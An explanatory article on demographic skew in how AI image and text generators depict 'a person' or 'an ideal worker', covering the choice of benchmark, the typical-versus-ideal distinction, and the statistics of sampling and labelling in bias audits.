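# Demographic bias in how AI systems depict the typical or ideal person

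## What a default depiction is and why it matters

People often ask artificial intelligence systems for "a person", "a good student" or "the ideal employee". A request like this, which names a person or a role but no gender, race, age or other demographic trait, is a *neutral prompt*. A system that answers with a picture or a story has to supply the missing details, including a gender, an apparent age and a skin colour, and many systems supply much the same details every time. The resulting person is a *default depiction*. Researchers treat default depictions as a form of demographic bias because the people in them often belong to historically privileged groups, though the evidence for this pattern is mixed.

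Some defaults are extreme, and they can differ between products. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent the prompt "a human being, photorealistic" 400 times to OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 1.5, and face-analysis software classed 99.2% of the resulting people as men. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, given the prompt "a person, photorealistic" 400 times, returned 99% women. Across both systems and four such prompts, the software classed more than 96% of the faces as white. These labels record *perceived* gender and race, meaning how a face looks to an observer or a classifier, because a generated person has no identity to check the label against.

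*Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), had already reported that two earlier generators, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, produced stereotyped images of people whether or not the prompts mentioned demographics.

### How a system fills in what the request leaves open

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the tokens that really came next tend to get high probabilities.

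A model that has learned only a moderate lean toward one group can still depict that group almost every time. Suppose a story has reached "The surgeon picked up", and the model gives "his" a probability of 70% and "her" 30% (these figures are invented and ignore every other word). Over a thousand runs, about 700 of the surgeons will be men. Many systems also have a setting called temperature, written T, which changes these probabilities before the program picks a word. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probability of "his" rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%.

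Many text-to-image models work by *diffusion*. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise using the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by the user's prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce many different people, some far more likely than others. Other generators build the picture from tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, and their output for a given prompt varies in the same way.

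An outsider can see that spread only by sampling many times, which is why Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each system. An auditor can learn very little from a single picture of a man, because a system that draws men 55% of the time and one that draws them 99% of the time would both be likely to produce it.

The first of those figures is roughly what a generator would produce if it copied the ratio of men to women in one well-known set of training images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) audits a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It found men in about 42% of the boxes that software had drawn around people and women in 35%, or about 55 men for every 45 women. OpenAI and Google do not publish what their image generators trained on, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a ratio like this would not by itself bring a system to 99%.

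A sentence can leave out demographic traits that a picture has to show. "A person crossed the road" is complete without a gender. A photorealistic face has some skin colour, some apparent age and usually a look that viewers read as male or female, so an image generator has to include these traits whether or not the user cared about them. A language model can leave them out for longer, until the story needs a pronoun or a name.

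Even when a user asks for a picture, a language model often determines the depicted person's demographics, because many products use one to expand a short request before the image model runs. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) records an expansion of "a cab driver" into an experienced driver in a vintage taxi, with the sun on "his weathered face". The user had specified neither gender nor age. Another expansion made a credit analyst a woman in her late twenties.

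### Typical, ideal and unmarked people

Whether a default counts as a mistake depends partly on whether the request was for a typical or an ideal person. A *typical* person resembles most members of a category. The typical nurse in the United States is a woman, as employment statistics show. An *ideal* person best meets the standards people attach to the category. The ideal nurse is careful, calm under pressure and good with patients, and employment statistics can't show what sex that person should be.

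An AI system that depicts "a nurse" as a woman nine times in ten may be describing the workforce accurately. But its developer cannot use workforce statistics to defend the same proportion for "the ideal nurse". Everyday phrases such as "a real nurse" or "a proper student" blur the distinction between typical and ideal, and in experiments, people's sense of what is normal reflects both how things are and how they ought to be.

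Defaults also show up in what people choose to mention. Linguists call this *markedness*. English, for example, marks plural nouns with a final -s and leaves singular nouns unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023), by Cheng and colleagues, traces how scholars extended the idea from grammar to social groups, noting that masculinity tends to be the unmarked gender and that American texts typically mention a person's race only when the person is not white. Similarly, "female doctor" is a marked phrase, while "male doctor" sounds odd unless the doctor's sex matters to the story.

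*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, gave "a photo of a person" a higher score than a caption that also named the person's race. The caption without race scored higher on 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces in three datasets. For Black and Asian faces, CLIP tended to favour the caption that named the race. The paper concludes that white is CLIP's default race. The contrast between groups supports this conclusion, but the default is weak, because in one dataset the caption with "white" in it scored at least as high for about two-thirds of white faces.

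Markedness could explain how a default arises even from a fairly varied set of pictures. If people caption a photograph of a white woman "a woman" and a photograph of a Black woman "a Black woman", then the word "woman" without a racial label appears mostly with white faces, and a model trained on those captions will learn that association. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) applies the idea to cultures. It treats the expansion of an English prompt that names no country as the unmarked case, then measures how much more detail the rewriting step adds when the prompt names a cultural setting.

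### The ideal worker and the ideal pupil

Sociologists wrote about ideals of this kind decades before image generators existed. The ideals they described had no explicit link to any group, but some groups fit them far better than others.

Joan Acker wrote the standard account of the default worker. In *Hierarchies, Jobs, Bodies* (1990), Acker disputed the assumption that organisations are gender neutral and that a job is an abstract thing anyone might fill, arguing that the supposedly universal worker is a man. Acker's later chapter *Gender and Organizations* (1999) sets out the reasoning. Organisation theory treats a job as an empty slot made of tasks, responsibilities and authority, with no body and no ties to anyone outside. The "perfect worker" for this slot puts the job first, works whatever hours the employer sets, and never has to leave because a child is ill. Men come close to this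 if they have wives or secretaries to look after the rest of life, while women, "almost by definition", do not.

Acker's fieldwork shows how the ideal enters job classifications and evaluations. The people who classified jobs for the state of Oregon did not intend to keep women's pay down, but they put 7,000 women employees into four job classes, although their work varied greatly in complexity and responsibility, and described the jobs at their least demanding. They classified the jobs that men mostly held in much finer detail and spread them over a wider range of pay. The job evaluation scheme awarded few points for a nurse's caring skills and more for an electrician's technical skills.

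Acker's argument is more about care duties than sex. She acknowledged that some men with families cannot meet the standard either, and a childless woman may well meet it better than a father raising children alone. Acker added race and class to her theory only in 2006, when she introduced the term "inequality regimes". Nkomo and Rodriguez (2019) observe in *Joan Acker's Influence on Management and Organization Studies* that this might seem rather late to scholars who had long refused to study gender separately from race and class.

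Howard Becker interviewed sixty teachers in Chicago's public schools for *Social-Class Variations in the Teacher-Pupil Relationship* (1952) and found that they measured children against an ideal pupil who was interested, hard-working, and already quick at schoolwork because of training at home. Their methods suited that pupil, and they described children largely by social class. One teacher said that children from slum areas "simply don't respond". In the teachers' accounts, children from well-off homes would take up an idea and go to see the thing in a museum, while those in between were respectful and willing but "not too brilliant".

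These judgements changed the teaching. The second-grade course called for nine new spelling words a week. One teacher covered all nine at a better-off school but only six with their best class at a slum school, where nobody in charge really expected more. Becker argued that the shortfall grows with each grade, and that low expectations therefore help produce the low achievement that seems to justify them. He relied on what teachers said in interviews, which is good evidence of the standard they were using but poor evidence of how much the children really differed when they arrived.

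### How a default can do harm

The ideals that Acker and Becker described shaped decisions about pay and teaching. A default depiction is at first only a picture or a paragraph, so it is less obvious whom it hurts. The usual vocabulary for describing such harm comes from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Crawford, Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

*Allocative harm* occurs when a system withholds a job, a school place or another good from members of a group. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) gives the example of high-achieving pupils in poor areas who receive lower grades because the calculation relies on their school's average. *Representational harm* comes from how a system portrays a group or leaves it out, apart from any decision about an individual. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites image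 searches for "doctor" that returned more men than women. No particular woman lost a job because of those searches, but on the paper's account they harm all women by damaging the standing of women as a group.

A default can do harm more directly through its effect on the people who see it. If a teacher asks an AI system for pictures of engineers for a classroom poster and gets twelve white men, every child in the room sees those twelve men. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that depictions can also affect which futures people imagine for themselves, and counts this as a separate kind of harm.

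Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish what a system does (stereotyping, demeaning or erasing) from the resulting harm, which is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Their definition of erasure includes making such a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, which comes closest to describing a default that leaves out whole groups. They hold that an output can entrench a hierarchy as soon as it appears, simply by reproducing it. Readers who doubt this will want evidence that viewers' beliefs changed, which an audit that counts faces cannot provide.

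The other route is through decisions about real people. Say a company has a language model score job applications, and the model's default "good engineer" is a young man. Applicants might then gain or lose marks according to how closely they resemble him, even though the instructions don't mention sex or age. The default would act as a hidden standard, much like Acker's empty slot.

*Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) mathematically defines two notions of stereotyping and shows how stereotyped representations inside a machine learning system can lead to allocative harm later on. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) likewise describes representational harm as "often upstream" of allocative harm, but says it can also do damage in its own right.

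The idea that a system judges people against its default depiction is a hypothesis, and it could easily be false of a given system. Drawing a person and scoring an application are different tasks. Different models often perform them, and training that changes one may not affect the other. In some tests of hiring and admissions decisions, models have favoured applicants from disadvantaged groups, so a model that describes mostly men by default may still score women higher.

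The hypothesis that a model's default depiction also works as its standard for judging people can be tested. An auditor can ask several models to describe a good engineer, record how often each describes a man, and then have each model score pairs of job applications that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name. If the hypothesis is right, models with a stronger male default should give male names a larger advantage, and changing a model's default should also change its scores. If the scores don't change, or female names score higher, the depictions may still affect the people who see them, but they don't predict how the model will score applicants.

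## Deciding what a depiction should be compared with

An auditor who counts how often a system depicts women must also specify how often it should depict them. This second figure is the *benchmark*, and the measured difference between the system's outputs and the benchmark is the *skew*. Nobody can check a claim that a system is "biased" without knowing the benchmark, because the same pictures can show too few women by one benchmark and too many by another.

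In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with both an even split and US employment statistics. In the three older versions, 12% to 20% of the pilots looked like women, which is far below half but above the 9% of American pilots who are women.

The benchmark also affected which version did best. The oldest and newest versions were almost equally far from an even split, at 28.9 and 29.1 points on average. The newest did clearly better against the workforce, underrepresenting women by an average of 20.4 points, compared with 27.1 for the oldest. Some of that difference arises because the second average lets a surplus of women in one job cancel a shortage in another.

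### One result against several benchmarks

The best-known figure in this field comes from a 2023 Bloomberg analysis. Its reporters used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 faces for each of 14 occupations, seven high-paying and seven low-paying, according to the summary in *Stable Biases*. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) reports that only 7% of the "doctor" images showed women, although women make up 39% of US doctors.

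Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) introduced the analysis as evidence that AI amplifies bias rather than just replicating it. *Amplification* means that the outputs are more skewed than the training data or the world, so the benchmark for this claim is the actual workforce.

Seven per cent of 300 pictures is about 21, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 11%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain a gap of 32 points. The choice of benchmark matters much more. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026) gives figures for American doctors in 2025. The OECD's *Doctors by age, gender and category* gives 2023 figures for other countries, most of them rich.

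| Benchmark for "a doctor" | Women in the benchmark | Shortfall if 7% of images show women |
|---|---|---|
| US doctors (Bloomberg's comparison) | 39% | 32 points |
| US paediatricians | 67.2% | 60 points |
| US orthopaedic surgeons | 7.0% | none |
| Doctors in Washington, DC | 51.3% | 44 points |
| Doctors in Utah | 28.1% | 21 points |
| Doctors in Japan and Korea | about 25% | about 18 points |
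| Doctors in the Baltic states | over 70% | over 63 points |
| National or world population | about 50% | about 43 points |
| Equal shares of men and women | 50% | 43 points |
| A user's own target of 60% (invented) | 60% | 53 points |

Few people would defend using orthopaedic surgeons as the benchmark for "a doctor", but the right benchmark for other job titles is much less clear. Gupta and Brown had to decide what "cleaner" meant, and found that women are about 29% of American janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution. Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners their models drew. This is below all three figures, but the gap ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points depending on the model and the benchmark.

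A prompt that names a place can remove some of the doubt about which population to compare the images with. Medical Economics (2024) reports that researchers led by Sang Won Lee of Harvard Medical School asked five image generators for pictures of doctors and physicians "in the United States", and that 93% of the 1,000 pictures showed men. Among real US physicians, 62% were men, according to AuntMinnie's *'AI, what does a doctor look like?'*. Naming a historical period narrows the comparison in the same way.

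An auditor has to choose which workforce figure to use and how to treat people whose race is unknown. Lee's team found that 82% of pictures showed white doctors, and compared this with a white share of 63% among US physicians. The AAMC's figure for 2025 is 55.8%, but its total includes the 8.5% of physicians whose race is unknown. Excluding them raises the white share to 61%.

### The case for and against each benchmark

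**A group's share of the occupation** is the natural comparison when a user wants a realistic picture, and it is needed to show that a system exaggerates real-world imbalances. But it carries over whatever kept people out of the job. A generator that drew women as 4% of construction workers would match the American workforce and score perfectly. The comparison also can't be made where no one has counted the group's share, as with "a smiling person".

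**The national or world population** suits a request for "a person" that names no occupation. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (OpenAI, 2022) applies it to occupations too, describing a technique for making images reflect "the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt such as "firefighter" gives no race or gender. By that standard, about half of the firefighters depicted should be women, compared with 8% of firefighters in the US workforce. This aim is reasonable for a children's book but poor for a documentary. OpenAI's published evidence also did not test whether the images matched the world's population. Users were 12 times more likely to say that images made with the technique included people of diverse backgrounds, but a generator could achieve that with proportions very different from the world's.

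A year later OpenAI was no longer trying to match any real population. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) concedes that the model's default may not match the makeup "of every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports any demographic measure, so outside auditors of those products have no stated target to hold the company to.

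Comparing depictions with **equal shares** requires no statistics and doesn't reward a system for repeating past exclusion. For men and women, equal shares are almost the same as population shares. For race, they depend on how the auditor draws the categories. The face-analysis software that Gupta and Brown used has six racial labels, including separate ones for "Asian" and "Indian", so those two groups together would get a third of all pictures. If the two labels were merged, their joint share would drop to a fifth. Equal shares can also hide a shortage. The newest Stable Diffusion version drew 55% of teachers as women, which is close to an even split but 19 points below women's share of US teachers.

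**The population of the user's own place** is an attractive benchmark for something like a classroom poster, because pupils will compare the picture with people they know. But the system has to know or guess where the user is, and a user in Utah may be writing about Latvia. Small places can also produce absurd benchmarks. AAMC's data include no women among the active physicians of American Samoa, so a system that drew only male doctors would show no skew by that benchmark.

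**Letting users set the target** makes the choice explicit. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a tool that takes a declared target, rewrites prompts to meet it and measures how far the results differ from it. They acknowledge that the tool does not stop anyone from choosing a biased target. Most users will never set a target, so someone still has to pick a default. Nizam and Davis used global statistics where they existed and equal shares of six skin types where they didn't.

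No single benchmark suits every request, but the request usually rules some of them out. A sensible auditor chooses a benchmark before looking at the pictures, explains the choice, and also reports a second one if a reasonable reader might have preferred it. An auditor who chooses afterwards could report the same 7% as no skew or as a skew of more than 60 points.

### Whether "normal" means average or ideal

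All these benchmarks concern how often groups appear, which fits a request for a typical person. But everyday words for typicality may also include some idea of what is good. Bear and Knobe tested this in four studies in *Normality*. In the first, 92 people split into three groups judged the average, ideal or normal amount of 20 everyday things. For daily television, they put the average at 4.00 hours, the ideal at 2.34 and the normal amount at 3.03. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 items.

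Ideals influenced what people called normal, but not equally for every item. People thought the average person reads about 10 books a year and should read 26, but they put the normal number at 9.9. Across the 20 items, people's estimates of the average alone explained 93% of the variation in what they called normal, and adding their ideals raised this to 96%.

Another of the studies is closer to the problem of depicting people. Participants read short descriptions of high-school teachers, grandmothers and members of six other categories, and rated how average, ideal or prototypical each was. Both averageness and idealness predicted the prototypicality ratings. The grandmother rated most average loved her grandchildren but sometimes got grumpy and wanted to be alone. Participants rated a sweet grandmother who told stories and knitted as less average but more prototypical.

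Kim and Murphy challenged earlier results of this kind in 2011. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes recount in *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* that Kim and Murphy suspected people asked for "the best example" of a category sometimes hear a request for "the best one". When Kim and Murphy designed studies to avoid that confusion, adults chose average members as representative, even in categories defined by a goal, and the researchers found no evidence that ideals played a part. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes found that young children tended to pick the very fastest cheetah to represent cheetahs, and that the preference for an average one emerged slowly with age.

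The objection applies to part of Bear and Knobe's grandmother study, because "good example" was one of the three phrases they used to measure prototypicality. It is much weaker against their last experiments, in which people saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool in different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked. People who were then asked to adjust a picture to a "normal" length moved it towards the lengths with high grades. Those asked for an "average" length did not, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average.

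Other research on how ideals relate to typicality is mixed. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, found that averages and ideals both affect which members of a category seem typical, and that their relative influence can change with context. Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel (2006), in *Ideals Aren't Always Typical*, argue for separating how good an example is from how typical it is.

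There is therefore fairly good evidence that people mix the typical with the ideal when they use the word "normal", but the evidence for the word "typical" is disputed. An auditor can avoid much of the dispute by using "typical" or "ideal" instead of "normal" or "a good example", both in prompts and in instructions to human raters. A model may still mix the two, because it learned from text by people who may mix them.

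### Why a headcount cannot settle what an ideal engineer looks like

About 16% of American engineers are women, according to the employment statistics that Gupta and Brown used. Suppose a developer cites this figure to defend a system that depicts "an ideal engineer" as a woman 16% of the time.

The workforce figure describes who holds the job, while the ideal depends on standards such as getting the calculations right, and sex isn't one of them. To infer the ideal from the figure, the developer must also assume that a group's share of the workforce reflects how well its members meet those standards.

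Medicine gives a reason to doubt that the makeup of a profession determines who its ideal member is. Women are about a quarter of doctors in Japan and Korea and over 70% in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, but the standards of good medicine vary far less. If headcounts determined the ideal, the ideal doctor would probably be a man in Japan and a woman in Latvia. In some countries, the ideal would also have changed from a man to a woman as more women qualified, even though what patients need had not changed.

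A better reply for the developer is that employers try to hire good engineers, so the workforce is already a selected group, and "an ideal engineer" could mean one of the best engineers there are. The relevant statistic would then be the share of women among the best engineers. This would equal their share among all engineers only if men and women were equally likely to be among the best. Someone would also have to decide who the best engineers are, and Acker's study of job evaluation in Oregon shows how a scoring scheme can undervalue the skills in women's jobs. The objection therefore succeeds for a user who wants a sample of outstanding real engineers, but it requires data on that group instead of on all engineers.

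A second objection is that the standard sometimes includes group membership. For instance, a patient may want a doctor of their own sex. The patient's wish then determines what the ideal doctor looks like, and the workforce share is still irrelevant.

### Measuring what the word "ideal" adds

An image generator still has to draw somebody, and an auditor may have no agreed benchmark for an ideal person. A simple subtraction gets round this:

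*contrast = a group's share under "an ideal engineer" − its share under "an engineer"*

If women appear in 10% of the pictures for "an engineer" and 4% for "an ideal engineer" (invented figures), the contrast is −6 points, meaning that the word "ideal" made women less common. Workforce statistics do not explain this drop, because whatever the model learned about who does the job should already affect the plain prompt. A positive contrast would mean the word made women more common.

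*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) shows how strongly one evaluative word, "beautiful", can change the gender of the people depicted. The study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate 100 images of each of several hospital professions. Adding "beautiful" raised the share of women among surgeons from 2% to 25%, among hospital directors from 1% to 50%, and among paramedics from 21% to 79%. These results concern looks and gender, so they don't establish that "ideal" has the same effect.

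In the same data, adding the word "neutral" raised the share of surgeons shown as women from 2% to 9%, so an auditor should also test a word that carries no praise, to see how much any extra word changes the result. The nurses were all women with every wording, so their contrast was zero. Because a zero contrast can occur when the default is already as extreme as possible, the auditor should report both shares along with the difference.

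The contrast may also be too small if the plain prompt already produces an idealised person, because adding the word "ideal" then changes the image less. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 defaulted to people who match "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty" even when the prompt didn't ask for beauty.

### Why one picture cannot match or miss a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of proportions, so a single portrait cannot be compared with it, and even a few portraits are weak evidence. If a generator matched the US medical workforce exactly, making 39% of its doctors female, a set of four portraits would contain no women about one time in seven. Ten men in a row would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen less than 1% of the time.

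A small set of pictures can easily mislead. For an article in Mind the Product, the author asked ChatGPT in April 2026 for one picture of a person in each of 11 jobs. Seven of the people were men and nine were white. The two who weren't white were a line cook and a janitor, and the author concluded that the model treats race as a status symbol. That may be right, but the conclusion depends heavily on two pictures, and the author describes the test as illustrative, not statistical.

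A single picture of twenty doctors has a demographic mix, but the model generates all twenty faces together, so they are not independent samples. An auditor would need many such pictures to estimate the mix the model usually produces.

The author had started the test while building a tool to make job advertisements for small businesses. A window-cleaning firm using it would get a picture of one young white man on a ladder, which is reasonable on its own. The skew would appear only across all the firms' advertisements, so the company running the tool could measure it but a single customer could not.

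## Running an audit: prompts, samples, labels and scores

After choosing a benchmark, an auditor has to write prompts, generate enough pictures, label the people in them and turn the labels into a score. A careless choice at any of these steps can change the result by more than the skew the auditor wants to measure. Balestri's 2026 study is a useful example of these steps because its design is simple and its pictures, measurements and code are public.

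Balestri ran each of the four prompts 400 times on each of two models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, producing 3,200 pictures. Balestri used the versions available on 28 January 2026 through Google's and OpenAI's APIs, which let a program use a model directly. Balestri fixed the picture size but otherwise kept the default settings, let the random starting point vary, and discarded no pictures.

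### Writing the prompts

The four prompts were "a human being", "an individual", "a person" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". The models responded to them differently, though most people would treat them as interchangeable.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
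| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four together | 70.6% | 6.3% |

An auditor who had tried only the "someone" prompt would have reported that GPT Image defaults to women. Wording also affected Gemini, where the number of men dropped from 54 in 400 to 2 in 400, far too large a change to be luck. The four prompts fall in the same order on both systems. Balestri calls the effect on Gemini negligible, which is fair if the question is whether the majority changes.

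Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested an older model, an early version of Stable Diffusion. They used prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and had people label the results. Women made up 18.6% of the faces for "an individual", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". Here too, "a person" produced more women than the other two phrases. Perhaps people use these words in different contexts online, but neither study tested that. Whatever the cause, an auditor should run several wordings and report the results for each one separately.

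Auditors also add words to prompts to get usable pictures. *Beyond the Prompt* used "a portrait of a surgeon" because "a surgeon" often produced a group scene. It also added style words, including "4K, HDR", after five of 100 test pictures did not look like photographs. Both steps are sensible, but nobody has shown that "4K, HDR" doesn't affect the gender of the people depicted. Running a small batch without the extra words would be an easy way to check.

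One test of descriptive words such as "beautiful" covered five hospital jobs and six models that anyone can download. FLUX.1-dev depicted 17% of surgeons as men when the prompt had no such word, 5% when it included "beautiful" and 67% when it included "corporate". The wording hardly changed Qwen-Image's results, which showed every surgeon as a man and every nurse as a woman with every wording.

*Beyond the Prompt* concludes that the word "corporate" favours men. The raw counts support this for FLUX but not in general. On FLUX, the word raised men's share in every job except nursing, which stayed entirely female. But it cut men's share of hospital directors from 72% to 25% on HiDream-I1-dev, and their share of paramedics from 82% to 72% on Stable Diffusion XL. An auditor therefore can't assume that a word that raises men's share in one model will raise it in another.

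Audits benefit from a wider set of prompts. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models.

### Searching for prompts automatically

Even a list of thousands covers only what its writers thought of. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, have a program look for neutral-sounding prompts that produce a strong skew. It gives each candidate prompt a score:

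*score = log(probability of the text) + λ × log(average probability that the picture shows a man)*

A language model, instructed not to reveal gender, builds several candidate prompts one token at a time. At each step, the program feeds the candidates to the image model, and a small classifier uses that model's internal activity to estimate how likely the picture is to show a man. The program averages this estimate over several random starting points, keeps the candidates with the best scores and extends them. The first term of the score keeps the text natural, the second favours prompts that produce men, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A search for prompts that produce women works the same way.

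On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts that the language model wrote without this guidance produced 69% men, and the strongest search raised that to 91%. When the search aimed for women, it raised their share from 27% to 66%. An auditor might never try some of the phrases the search found. For example, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

The search deliberately finds extreme cases, so the 91% does not estimate what ordinary users get. Strong guidance also tends to produce prompts that reveal the person's demographic group. Plitsis and colleagues had to remove about a sixth of the prompts from their strongest searches on this model for that reason, and one of the examples they print still describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". The method needs access to the image model's internal activity, so outsiders can't run it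 on Gemini or GPT Image, but they could find prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one.

### How many pictures to generate

The share of men in a batch of pictures is an estimate of the model's true rate. If the share is *p* in a sample of *n* pictures, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is:

*p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

GPT Image drew men in 63.7% of 400 pictures of "a person". The standard error is 0.024, so the 95% margin of error is about 4.7 percentage points and the interval runs from about 59% to 68%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures, so it would have been about 9 points with 100 pictures and a little over 2 with 1,600. The 100 pictures per combination in *Beyond the Prompt* are enough to establish a swing from 5% to 67%, but not a five-point difference between two shares near 50%.

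The formula fails when a group never appears, because it then gives a margin of zero. DeepFace, the face-analysis software that Balestri used, labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black. If the software labels a fraction *p* of Gemini's pictures as Black in the long run, the chance of seeing none in 1,600 is (1 − *p*)^1600. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.19%, so a rate above roughly 0.2% is unlikely. Dividing three by the number of pictures gives approximately the same upper bound, which is about 0.75% for a single prompt with 400 pictures.

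These intervals cover only the random variation between runs of the prompts the auditor used. Across all four prompts, 70.6% of GPT Image's people were men, and the formula gives an interval of 68% to 73%, but none of the four prompts has a share inside that interval. If the four wordings were a random sample of all the neutral wordings a user might type, the margin on the average would be more than 50 points in each direction. The 1,600 pictures are therefore strong evidence about these four prompts but very weak evidence about any other neutral wording. An auditor with a fixed budget will often learn more from 40 prompts run 40 times each than from four prompts run 400 times each.

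Combining results can also hide a skew. Together, the two systems Balestri tested drew 38.5% men, which looks like a mild lean towards women, but one drew 6.3% men and the other 70.6%. Plitsis and colleagues describe the same effect across jobs. Given a hand-written list of occupation prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 53% men because male-dominated and female-dominated jobs cancelled out.

Calculating the skew for each prompt on each system, then averaging the sizes regardless of direction, keeps opposite skews from cancelling out. Balestri's pooled figure is 11.5 points from an even split, while the eight combinations of prompt and system are on average 38 points from an even split.

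### Who or what labels the pictures

In *Beyond the Prompt*, the researchers labelled the gender of all 15,000 people by eye. They found almost no ambiguous cases, because the models drew such strongly gendered figures. Outsiders who can't see the prompts would be better coders, because they wouldn't know what the researchers expected to find. Race is harder to label than gender. For *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, ten trained annotators from several ethnic backgrounds checked one another's labels on 1,000 generated pictures.

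Most large audits label images with software because hand labelling is slow, so they should measure how often the software is wrong. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers asked two generators for groups in which everyone had the same gender and race, such as three Black women, and treated the requested gender and race as the correct labels for every face. The table compares their results on 1,832 faces with those from *BiasIG*.

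| Software | Test pictures | Gender correct | Race correct | Age correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 1,832 faces in groups | 92.7% | 87.7% | not tested |
| FairFace | 1,832 faces in groups | 99.7% | 95.7% | not tested |
| CLIP | 1,832 faces in groups | 99.9% | 95.3% | not tested |
| CLIP | *BiasIG*'s 1,000 pictures | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| InternVL, after extra training on faces | *BiasIG*'s 1,000 pictures | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

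CLIP labelled race correctly 95% of the time in one test and 71% in the other. The tests may have used different versions of CLIP and different racial categories, but the gap is a reason not to rely on an accuracy figure measured on someone else's images. The test on groups also scored labels against the person requested, not the person drawn. If a generator ignored the request and drew a white woman, labelling her correctly would count as an error. The test covered only four racial groups, leaving out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups.

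DeepFace did worst of the three tools in that test, but this probably matters little for Balestri's gender results. If DeepFace had mistaken even 5% of women for men, it would have labelled at least 5% of Gemini's pictures of "a person" as men, but it labelled only 1%. Similarly, it could hardly have labelled 99.2% of GPT Image's pictures of human beings as men if it often mistook men for women. It must have made few errors on these pictures, perhaps because a single large face is easier to classify than a face in a group.

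The race results are less reliable. DeepFace labeled only 50 of GPT Image's 1,600 people (about 3%) as a race other than white. Its error rate on race in the test was much higher than 3%, so the exact numbers for the smaller groups mean little.

### Correcting a count for known errors

An auditor who knows how often the software errs can correct for it. Teo and colleagues give the formula, which for the share of women is:

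*corrected share = (labelled share − false rate) / (hit rate − false rate)*

The hit rate is the fraction of women whom the software labels as women, and the false rate is the fraction of men whom it labels as women. In an invented example, the software labels 135 of 1,000 people as women, with a hit rate of 90% and a false rate of 5%. The corrected share of women is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. This fits the original count, because in a group of 100 women and 900 men the software would label 90 of the women and 45 of the men as women, or 135 people in total.

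The raw count in this example overstates the number of women by more than a third, even though the software classifies 94.5% of the people correctly. Such errors matter most when one group is rare, because a small misclassified fraction of a large group can outnumber the rare group.

Teo and colleagues tested the correction formula on faces generated by StyleGAN2. Human labellers classed 64.2% of the faces as women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy labelled 61% as women, and the formula corrected this to 63.8%. Some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements smaller than this classifier's error.

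The correction also widens the interval. In the invented example, dividing the sampling margin of 2.1 points by 0.85 raises it to 2.5, and uncertainty about the error rates would widen it further. If the corrected share comes out negative, the auditor has probably used error rates that don't fit the pictures. To correct the shares of several racial groups, the auditor needs a table of how often the software mistakes each group for each of the others.

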